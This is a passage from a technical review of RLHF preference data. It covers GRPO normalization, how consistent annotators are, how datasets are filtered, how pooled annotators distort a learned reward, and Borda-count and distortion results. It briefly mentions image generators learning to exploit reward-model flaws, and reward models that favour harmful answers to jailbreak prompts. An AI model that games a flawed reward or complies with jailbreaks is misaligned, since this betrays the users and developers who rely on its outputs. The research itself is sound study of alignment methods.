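Vojnovic and Yun show that with groups of two, GRPO uses only the sign of the reward gap. If we combine such groups with the ordinary KL penalty, the effective gap between two answers is always 1. At λ = 1 and with an even starting policy, the better answer ends up at 73% on every prompt, regardless of the size of the original gap. GRPO's own penalty differs from ordinary KL, so the exact percentages under it are different. According to Vojnovic and Yun, dropping the division by the standard deviation and using ordinary KL restores the exponential formula for RLHF.

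In larger groups, dividing by the group's standard deviation preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores for the same prompt, but it can magnify errors in the reward model. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generators, calls this an "illusory advantage". When a reward model gives nearly identical scores to all the images in a group, the division turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages, and the generator learns to exploit flaws in the reward model.

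### The dispute over the division

Researchers have argued since early 2025 about whether to keep the standard deviation. Most of the argument is about rewards from automatic checkers, which give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These rewards have the same unit on every prompt, so a small spread means the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that if the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it multiplies the question's weight by 1/√(p(1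 − p)). This factor is 2.0 for a question the model gets right half the time and 4.6 for one it gets right 5% of the time. In effect, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. They also calculate that, on a set of 215,608 maths problems, the division raises the share of the training signal on extreme problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

*DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO is still biased because a weight of p(1 − p) remains. That weight comes from the slope of the success rate, which is flat near 0% and 100%, so Dr. GRPO still maximizes average accuracy. Whether the weight counts as a bias depends on whether average accuracy is the right goal.

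Ge and colleagues defend the division as a way of adapting the step size. The objective is flatter on questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong, so training can safely take larger steps on them. They prove that dividing speeds up convergence under assumptions that include one correct answer per question and no interference between questions. In their experiments, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation worked best for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the normalization schemes were statistically indistinguishable. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the company Mistral, also found no significant difference between normalizing by group, normalizing across a minibatch of many prompts and not normalizing.

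In other settings, the division clearly changes what the model learns. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models trained to predict the probability of chance events became overconfident with the division but stayed calibrated without it. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, the model's two predictions are 90% and 99%, and the reward is the log of the probability given to what happened. The 99% prediction scores 0.10 higher when the event occurs and 2.30 lower when it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.14 lower. After the division, the gap is the same size in both cases, and the 99% prediction scores higher nine times out of ten. As in the drug example, its frequent small gains now outweigh its rare large loss.

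*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found another such effect with a reward that included a diversity bonus. The division shifted the balance that training reaches between two answers by up to 0.19, and a 9-billion-parameter model settled within 0.01 of the predicted balance.

Some methods control the size of updates without erasing differences between prompts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, recommend subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed 6. Both methods use one factor for all the prompts in a batch, so they keep real differences in importance but also the distortion from annotator noise. Learned gaps of 2 and 0.5, for example, would still differ by a factor of four. Developers have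 reason to prefer these methods if they trust the relative sizes of gaps across prompts. If they think those sizes are mostly noise, they may do better with GRPO's division, which at least treats prompts alike.

### Near-unanimous preferences

The largest gaps on a reward scale are also the least certain, because log odds stretch vote shares near 100%. Raising a share from 98.01% to 99.99% adds 5.3 to the gap, which at λ = 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 200. In a sample of 100 votes, those shares differ by only about two votes.

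*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that this uncertainty spreads to other comparisons. Suppose answers A and B each beat a bad answer C almost every time, and nobody compares A with B. The fitted gap between A and B is then the difference between their two large gaps over C. In the paper's example, B beats C 98% of the time and the data have A beating C 99% of the time. Two training runs fit the 99% figure slightly differently, as 99.99% and 98.01%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first run predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 96%), and the second predicts 50%. A slightly lower fit would rank B above A, so this problem can affect even best-of-N.

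Xu and Kankanhalli also tested the effect in a language model, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples. They varied how often the second beat the third and left out comparisons between the first and third. Fairly small changes in the data could move the trained model's preferences from near 0% to near 100%. Some of these jumps happened where the theory didn't predict them, and they suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in optimization may be the cause. The experiment shows that DPO can be this sensitive, but only partly supports their explanation.

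Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken the strongest preferences. They suggest that the fragility may be acceptable in a model used only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and that weakening may suit general-purpose models better. However, weakening preferences by capping every vote share at 95% would limit the reward gap between any directly compared pair to 2.94. In the drug example, this would make the dangerous dose look even less serious than it already does.

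## How consistent are annotators, and does stated strength track consistency?

The examples so far have used invented amounts of annotator noise. Researchers can measure this noise by giving the same person the same comparison again later, which yields a test-retest rate. More often, they give one comparison to several people and measure inter-annotator agreement, which also depends on how much those people's preferences differ.

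A 70% vote for answer A can come from a wavering crowd, whose members each pick A 70% of the time, or from a divided one, whose members never change their minds. In either crowd, two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. We can tell the crowds apart only by asking the same people again, since members of the wavering crowd repeat their own choice 58% of the time and members of the divided crowd always do. More labels would reveal that everyone in the wavering crowd leans towards A, but in the divided crowd they would only measure the size of the minority, and the fitted reward gap would not describe any member's preference.

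### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test-retest study. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. One language model wrote both answers, but it had notes about the participant's life and tastes for only one of them. The researchers picked pairs in which the notes had substantially changed the answer. Participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two "about the same". Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The first time, they had preferred one answer in every pair. They preferred the same answer again in 51 of the 75.

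| First label | Same side again | Rate | 95% interval | Implied p | Implied b × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 75% | 71% | 0.9 (0 to 1.7) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% | 85% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.4) |
| Either | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 78% | 80% | 1.4 (0.8 to 1.9) |

The last two columns need a correction because a repeat rate compares two noisy answers. If someone picks their preferred answer with probability p each time, their two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², since they can pick the preferred answer both times or neither time. A repeat rate of 73.9% therefore gives p = 85%, which has log odds of 1.7. Treating 73.9% as p would give log odds of only 1.0.

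People repeated "much better" choices 15 percentage points more often than "slightly better" ones, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from −7 to 37. If both kinds of choice were equally consistent, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The true uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests, because only ten people supplied all the judgments and one erratic participant could move either rate. The results are also compatible with people choosing at random when they answered "slightly better", which would lead them to repeat 50% of those choices.

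The implied values are also approximate because participants could answer "about the same" on the second occasion, which counts as a miss but isn't a reversal. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. If the same share of the repeats were ties, people would have chosen the same answer as before in about 83% of the repeats that weren't ties, and the overall b × gap would be 2.3 instead of 1.4.

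The formula also assumes that all comparisons in a row are equally noisy. The "much better" rate would look the same if half the choices were coin flips and people repeated their choice 98% of the time on the other half. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of "much better" choices, and describes this as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. But the highest accuracy a model could reach depends on how the noise is spread across pairs, not on the repeat rate alone. A predictor that always named each person's more frequent choice would match a single label 85% of the time if all pairs were equally noisy, or 74% if half were coin flips. The model may therefore have up to 12 points left to gain.

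### Steadier answers to a different question

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found much steadier judgments. Eight annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. For each of the three ratings, the researchers repeated 24 judgments with the answers swapped. Annotators gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 19 for meaning and 18 for form, and their scores never changed by more than one point.

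The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the similarity study, people saw the repeat in the same session, after at least 12 other items, so they may have remembered their first rating. They also had written criteria and worked examples, whereas people in the memory study were asked only which answer they would rather receive. The scoring also differs, because the memory study counts a one-point move on the preference scale as a miss if it turns "slightly better" into "about the same". Qiu's annotators made one-point moves in 5 to 8 of every 24 repeats. With only 24 repeats per rating, the true rate of larger moves could still be as high as about 12%.

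Several people also rated each pair in this study, so we can compare annotators' agreement with themselves to their agreement with each other. When annotators rated meaning, all 24 repeat ratings were within one point of the first, but two different annotators came that close in only 81.5% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.33. Like the divided crowd, these annotators had fairly stable individual judgments that differed from person to person. They were judging similarity, though, and preferences may behave differently.

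### How often annotators agree with each other

MultiPref is one of the few public preference datasets that keep every annotator's label. According to *ResponseRank*, two experts with a relevant graduate degree and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of them. Some of these disagreements are between a tie and a preference rather than between opposite preferences, since about a quarter of MultiPref's labels are ties.

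Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted comparisons where annotators favoured different answers and at least one annotator's preference was more than slight. Such comparisons made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset before the company filtered it. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and gives more weight to larger disagreements, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

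Published agreement figures for the HelpSteer datasets are far higher because their creators filtered out disagreement first. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after filtering. For preference labels on the same answers, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a rise from 0.49 to 0.84, and to 0.88 after also excluding comparisons whose average rounded to zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for the larger HelpSteer3 after similar filtering.

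The preference filter takes labels from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to +3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero. It keeps the three closest labels for each comparison and discards the comparison if those three span more than two points. If four annotators answer −2, +1, +1 and +2, the filter drops the −2, and the remaining labels all favor Response 2. Kappa calculated after this step therefore depends on the filter as much as on how well the annotators agreed.

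Filtering also widens the reward gaps that a model learns. Suppose a developer keeps only the comparisons on which three independent annotators agree. If each annotator picks A with probability p, the share of kept comparisons that favour A is p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³), whose log odds are three times those of p. A 70% preference becomes a 93% preference, and the fitted gap grows from 0.85 to 2.54. NVIDIA's filter is looser, but it also widens the gaps.

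### Is the disagreement taste or noise?

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement reflects people's tastes rather than errors. Three of them read samples of disputed comparisons and labelled the likely causes, allowing more than one per comparison. They cited verbosity in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, requests with several valid readings in 20% and 22%, and errors in only 14% and 24%.

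This is good evidence that people have understandable reasons to disagree, but it doesn't measure carelessness. The "errors" are factual mistakes and malfunctions in the AI answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The list of causes doesn't include annotators clicking the wrong button. A plausible reason for disagreement also doesn't rule out inconsistency within one person, since someone who mildly prefers short answers may choose the long one next week.

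Noise alone could make annotators with identical tastes disagree as often as MultiPref's did. Suppose four such annotators each pick the better answer 80% of the time, the value implied by the 68% repeat rate. They would be less than unanimous on 59% of comparisons, compared with 39% in MultiPref. The tasks and the treatment of ties differ, so this doesn't show that MultiPref's disagreement is noise.

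The same problem affects comparisons between groups of annotators. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Inconsistency alone could produce about this much disagreement, even if experts and crowdworkers had the same taste. If all four people shared one preference and each followed it 82% of the time, the two groups would choose opposite winners on about 9% of such comparisons, ignoring ties.

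Much of this disagreement averages out when developers only rank models. Jha found the same order of six models with expert and crowd labels, although he calculates an 86% chance that a ranking of ten would change somewhere. But a reward model learns from individual comparisons, where the disagreement remains. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that a person matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time, even though they had selected annotators who agreed with their own judgments.

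### Do stronger labels predict agreement?

If "much better" reflects a larger b × gap, other people with similar tastes should agree with that preference more often. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's label, kept the cases in which all the others favoured the same answer, and checked whether that annotator favoured it too.

| Average strength of the other labels | Missing annotator agreed |
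|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 100% |

The difference between the top and bottom groups is 3.65 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 4.3, but the test would have given this result even if strength carried no information about agreement in the original labels, because the dataset's filter guarantees the two 100% figures. The filter discards any comparison whose three labels span more than two points. If the other two labels average more than 1.5, at least one of them must be a 2 or a 3, which is at least three points from −1, the weakest possible vote for the opposite answer. A reversal can therefore survive only if both of the other annotators said "slightly better".

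Khorasani and colleagues state that their test doesn't establish that the steps between labels are equal or that strength measures confidence. They also note that the test, like choices alone, can't distinguish a larger reward gap from less noise.

In unfiltered data, annotators often strongly prefer opposite answers, so a strong preference can be stable for one annotator but still predict other people's preferences poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that on 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. For HelpSteer2, they counted a difference of at least two points between an annotator's helpfulness ratings of the two answers as a significant preference.

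Jha's results also give reason to doubt that agreement simply rises with the difference in quality. He sorted MultiPref comparisons by how far apart the two models were in overall quality. Expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of comparisons between the most closely matched models and 51% between the most widely separated. Bradley-Terry would predict less disagreement for widely separated models. But a better model doesn't give a better answer every time, and these figures depend on how Jha broke ties, so the result is only suggestive.

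Annotators from different vendors may also use the same label to mean different things. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI mostly chose "better", while those from Translated, who judged the multilingual prompts, tended to choose milder labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar answers. If the first explanation is right, "better" doesn't indicate the same preference strength from both vendors.

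This leaves the three-day study as the most direct evidence that stated strength tracks consistency. Its estimate is in the expected direction but is too imprecise to set the size of a reward gap. Methods that use agreement as a training signal for strength need stronger evidence that the two are linked.

### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Repeat rates near 50% may mean that some annotators have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in RLHF, especially for questions about values. They borrow two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway. The classic evidence is Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political questions correlated only weakly over time. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the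 spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked annotators' consistency in PRISM, whose participants score AI answers out of 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (19.9%). They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent 56% of the time. Both figures can be right only if the more consistent people supplied most of the cases, so the pooled 19.9% seems the safer summary.

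They then examined 44 cases in which the same exchange had received scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares don't show how common either type is, because the sample contains only large inconsistencies. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish the two types by whether the content gives any basis for a preference, so inconsistent scores for a greeting count as a non-attitude almost by definition.

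An annotator's choices can be stable even when their scores are not. Someone whose standards drift might score every answer 30 points higher on one day than on another, yet choose the same answer from every pair on both days. This is one reason to collect comparisons rather than scores.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, tests sensitivity to wording. One hundred annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The overall inconsistency rate of 35.7% is a misleading measure of this sensitivity because it includes pairs in which one prompt should get a higher rating. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. Wording clearly matters to some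 people, but three pairs are too few to estimate how much it matters in general.

If people choose at random between two greetings, their votes split evenly and Bradley-Terry learns a gap near zero, which is a sensible reward for a choice nobody cares about. A better noise model could handle inconsistency if it were always symmetric like this, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it isn't. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look both consistent and strict.

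A cue that pushes all annotators the same way is more dangerous than random choices, because random choices only shrink a preference gap, while the cue creates one. The order of the responses may be such a cue. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether annotators favoured the response they read last or stronger models happened to write more of the second responses.

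The data support the claim that some people judge the same content very differently on different occasions, but saying that these people have no preference is an interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing unstable annotators would improve a reward model.

### Fatigue, strain and other changes in the rater

A person's consistency may also change as they work. A tired annotator might read less carefully, which would lower b. A change of mood could instead alter which answer the person prefers, which would change the gap.

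Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, focus on the second possibility. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for instance after hours of violent or distressing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If this raised the vote for such answers by 15 percentage points in a fifth of all labels, their overall share would rise by 3 points. An even split would become 53%, and the reward gap would move from 0 to 0.12. More labels wouldn't remove the shift, because it is always in the same direction.

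These numbers are illustrative, and the proposal is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, but say they have no direct evidence that it affects preference labels. They propose auditing whether labels drift as a session goes on or after a run of distressing prompts. Stable labels, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. Developers who have annotator identities and timestamps could run much of this audit on existing data. Repeating some comparisons early and late in a session would be a more direct test, because annotators would judge the same pair of answers both times.

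### Stated confidence and accuracy

Annotators could report how sure they are, and developers could then give uncertain labels less weight. This works only if the reports are calibrated, so that people who say they are 90% sure are right about 90% of the time. Calibration is hard to check for preferences because there is often no outside answer to compare them with. Researchers can compare them with the person's later choice instead, but they need the same correction as before. Someone who follows their preference 90% of the time, and correctly says so, will repeat a choice only 82% of the time because either choice can depart from the preference, so the 8-point gap is not a sign of overconfidence.

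The labels discussed above can't replace such reports, because the HelpSteer scales and the scale in the three-day study record how much better people judged an answer to be, and a person can be certain of a slight preference. The 74% repeat rate for "much better" therefore doesn't show that those participants were overconfident.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, to predict which answer each participant had called much better and to state its confidence from 1 to 100. The model was right about 58% of the time. Its confidence averaged 76.6 when it was right and 73.8 when it was wrong, so weighting its labels by confidence would hardly reduce the influence of its mistakes. These results don't show whether human annotators' confidence tracks their accuracy better or worse than the model's does.

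## What happens when annotators with different noise levels are pooled?

Developers usually combine labels from many annotators and train the reward model on them without identifying who gave which label. Pooling averages the annotators' choice probabilities, not their rewards. If some annotators are more consistent than others, these two averages can rank the answers differently.

### An average of logistic curves

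Suppose two annotators judge every pair equally often. One is consistent, with b = 4, and the other is noisy, with b = 0.5. If both have the same reward gap, the pooled share of votes for A is

½ σ(4 × gap) + ½ σ(0.5 × gap).

The table shows the result for several gaps. In the last row, the consistent annotator prefers A and the noisy one prefers B.

| True gaps | Consistent annotator picks A | Noisy annotator picks A | Pooled share for A | Pooled log odds |
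|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A by 1 | 98.2% | 62.2% | 80.2% | 1.40 |
| Both prefer A by 2 | 99.97% | 73.1% | 86.5% | 1.86 |
| Both prefer A by 4 | 100% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 |
| A by 1 against B by 1 | 98.2% | 37.8% | 68.0% | 0.75 |

For a single logistic curve, the log odds are b × gap, so doubling the gap doubles them. In the pooled data, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 raises them by only a third. For very small gaps, the pooled log odds rise by 2.25 per unit of gap, which is the average of the two b values. For large gaps, they rise by only about 0.5 per unit, because the consistent annotator makes almost no mistakes and the noisy one casts nearly all the votes for B. The pooled curve is therefore not logistic for any b, and it compresses large gaps more than small ones.

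This causes a problem even though the two annotators have exactly the same preferences. Suppose both prefer A to B by 1 and B to C by 1, and so A to C by 2. The pooled log odds are 1.40 for A over B, 1.40 for B over C and 1.86 for A over C, but Bradley-Terry requires the last gap to be the sum of the first two, which is 2.80. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best fit has gaps of 1.15, 1.15 and 2.30. It predicts that 76% of votes favor A over B and 91% favor A over C, while the actual shares are 80% and 87%. The order is still right, and in this example so are the relative sizes of the gaps, but only because the scores are fitted jointly to comparisons of all three pairs. If annotators never compared A with C, the fitted gap between them would be 2.80. If A and C were instead the only two responses to a separate prompt, it would be 1.86.

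### Consistent annotators gain influence

When the annotators disagree, the pooled fit favours the answer preferred by the more consistent one. In the last row of the table, their preferences are equally strong and opposite, so neither answer is better on average, yet the pooled fit favours A by 0.75. The votes would split evenly only if b × gap were the same size for both annotators, so the noisy one would have to prefer B by 8.

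A consistent annotator can even outweigh a majority of noisy ones. If two more noisy annotators also prefer B by 1, three of the four annotators prefer B, each by the same amount as the fourth prefers A. The share for A is (98.2% + 3 × 37.8%) / 4 = 53%, so the reward model still ranks A first.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that pooled training gives confident users too little weight. They assume that everyone's noise is the same size, so a user who chooses more consistently must care more. They prove that when rewards are linear in an answer's features and the differences between answers' features are normally distributed, the pooled fit is proportional to a weighted average of the users' rewards. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of their choices. This is 0.24 for a user who chooses A 62% of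 the time and 0.02 for one who chooses it 98% of the time. In their example, 70% of users prefer one answer by 1 and 30% prefer the other by M. The first answer gets just over half the votes however large M is, so the reward model favours the majority even as the minority's loss grows without limit.

They go too far in adding that users with almost no variance are ignored in the limit. As a user's rewards grow, the weight shrinks in proportion, so the product of the two levels off instead of vanishing, and a user who is certain still affects the pooled result.

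The two conclusions are compatible. In the table, the consistent annotator's b is eight times the noisy annotator's. At a gap of 1, the consistent annotator's vote share is 48 points above an even split and the noisy annotator's is 12 points above it, a ratio of about four. Consistent annotators therefore get less influence than b × gap would give them, but more than their preference strength would. This is too little influence if they are consistent because they care more, and too much if they are consistent for some other reason.

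To correct the underweighting, Aouad and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry loss with one that counts only how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. They prove that this recovers the order of the users' average rewards if individual rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with artificial users modelled on real people, the method cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But if users differ in noise, the method targets the average of b × gap. In the four-person example, that average favours A by 0.63, while the average gap favours B by 0.5. Removing the extra influence of consistent annotators would require an estimate of each person's b.

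Some developers may want consistent annotators to keep their extra influence. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that AI developers might depart from anonymity, the democratic norm that a voting rule should treat all voters alike, for instance because some evaluators are more experienced. On a factual question, consistent annotators may well be better informed. But consistency is a poor proxy for expertise, since someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. The extra influence may also favour some points of view over others. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the more consistent annotators were also stricter. If the same is true of comparisons, pooling biases a reward model towards strictness. Developers couldn't easily predict who these annotators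 are, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

### Can we compare one person's gap with another's?

The examples above assume that a reward gap of 1 means the same for everyone. Neither a person's choices nor the trades they would accept can establish this, yet multiplying one person's rewards by 10 may change which answer has the higher average reward.

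Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such comparisons make sense. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so anyone who adds them up is making a value judgment. John Harsanyi replied in the 1950s that people make these comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. He also proved that if individuals and society all choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues cite this theorem to justify averaging users' rewards, but it doesn't supply the weights, and choosing equal ones requires the comparison that Robbins rejected.

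Amartya Sen took a position in between. We can be confident that the burning of Rome hurt the other Romans more than it pleased Nero, even if we don't know the exact exchange rates between their feelings. Rough comparisons like this are often enough. In the four-person example, if nobody's unit is worth more than twice anybody else's, three losses of 1 still outweigh one gain worth at most 2.

A developer could instead set the exchange rate by convention, for example by rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1. This gives people an equal say, but someone who barely cares about any of the answers then counts as much as someone who cares a great deal. Using only each person's ranking avoids comparing rewards across people, but Arrow's theorem limits how those rankings can be combined. Conitzer and colleagues summarize the theorem: if a rule for producing a group ranking respects unanimous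 preferences, and ranks each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two, then one person must dictate the result.

Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone doesn't avoid the issue either. It sets b to 1 for every annotator, which makes the size of each person's noise the common unit, and that choice is hard to justify ethically.

### Unsure people and divided people

The fitted gap between A and B is 0.41 whether every annotator picks A 60% of the time or 60% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. But the two crowds don't benefit equally from getting A. Suppose that each person would be better off by 1 with the option they prefer, and that everyone in the first crowd prefers A but chooses very noisily. Giving everyone A instead of B then makes the first crowd better off by 1 per person on average, and the second by only 0.2, because 60% of its members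 gain 1 and 40% lose 1.

The two crowds also need different remedies. More careful labelling would help the wavering crowd. The divided crowd may need more than one answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) illustrates this with two equally common types of user. Each type gets utility 1 from its own favourite and 0 from the other type's. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, but one that can distinguish the types achieves 1.

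Firm disagreement sometimes comes from different readings of the instructions rather than different tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Such annotators can disagree even if each is perfectly consistent. In that case the developer should fix the instructions before considering personalized answers.

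The distinction matters even more to a developer who cares about how benefits are distributed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them ranks the first answer higher. With one comparison per person, no method can apply such a rule reliably, because universal indifference and an even split between strong opposing preferences both produce a 50% vote. According to the studies it surveys, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences under mild structural conditions.

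### Pooled reward learning as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, including an annotator's identity and the noise in a single judgment. The paper proves that a reward model trained with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average share of the vote against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a separate score for every answer.

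The reason is similar to the one behind the log-odds result for a single pair. The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted average vote share equals its actual one. The predicted share rises with the answer's reward, so the answer with the higher actual share must have the higher reward.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
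| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. In total, C gets 25 votes, B 24 and A 20, so a reward model would rank C first although most voters prefer B to C. If the developer replaced each split vote with its majority label before training, as is common, each option would win one contest and all three would tie.

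The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of B that everybody finds exactly as good. If ties count as half a vote, B now has 35.5 votes and C has 35, so B moves ahead of C although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates are common in language-model data, because a model often gives the same answer in slightly different words.

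Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when annotators choose without noise, an answer's Borda count is its percentile in each person's own ranking, averaged across people, so it doesn't reflect how strongly anyone prefers one answer to another. They illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. The minority who lose out may need that information to afford college.

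Pooling preserves the order of average utilities under some conditions, such as when individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution puts some weight on values near zero. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because people's opinions vary much more about that one topic than about the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from noiseless comparisons with hidden context. They suggest that extreme preferences don't always deserve their full weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

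They tested the effect of hidden context on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The researchers gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, and one trained on both sets did so 25% of the time. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A wide range is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether raters were careless or following different instructions.

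### How much average utility can pooling lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by a ratio called distortion. This is the best average utility any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy might achieve only half the best possible average utility. The paper assumes that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each user's choices follow Bradley-Terry with the same b, and that labels are unlimited.

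They compare RLHF and DPO with Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the pairwise votes directly instead of fitting a reward. It looks for a policy whose answers get at least half the votes, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. With the 23 voters, this policy would answer B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. The table shows how distortion grows when b is large.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
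|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about b/2 | about b/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about b, at most of order b² | at least exponential in b, or unbounded for some ways of pairing answers |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about b/2 | at least about b/2 |

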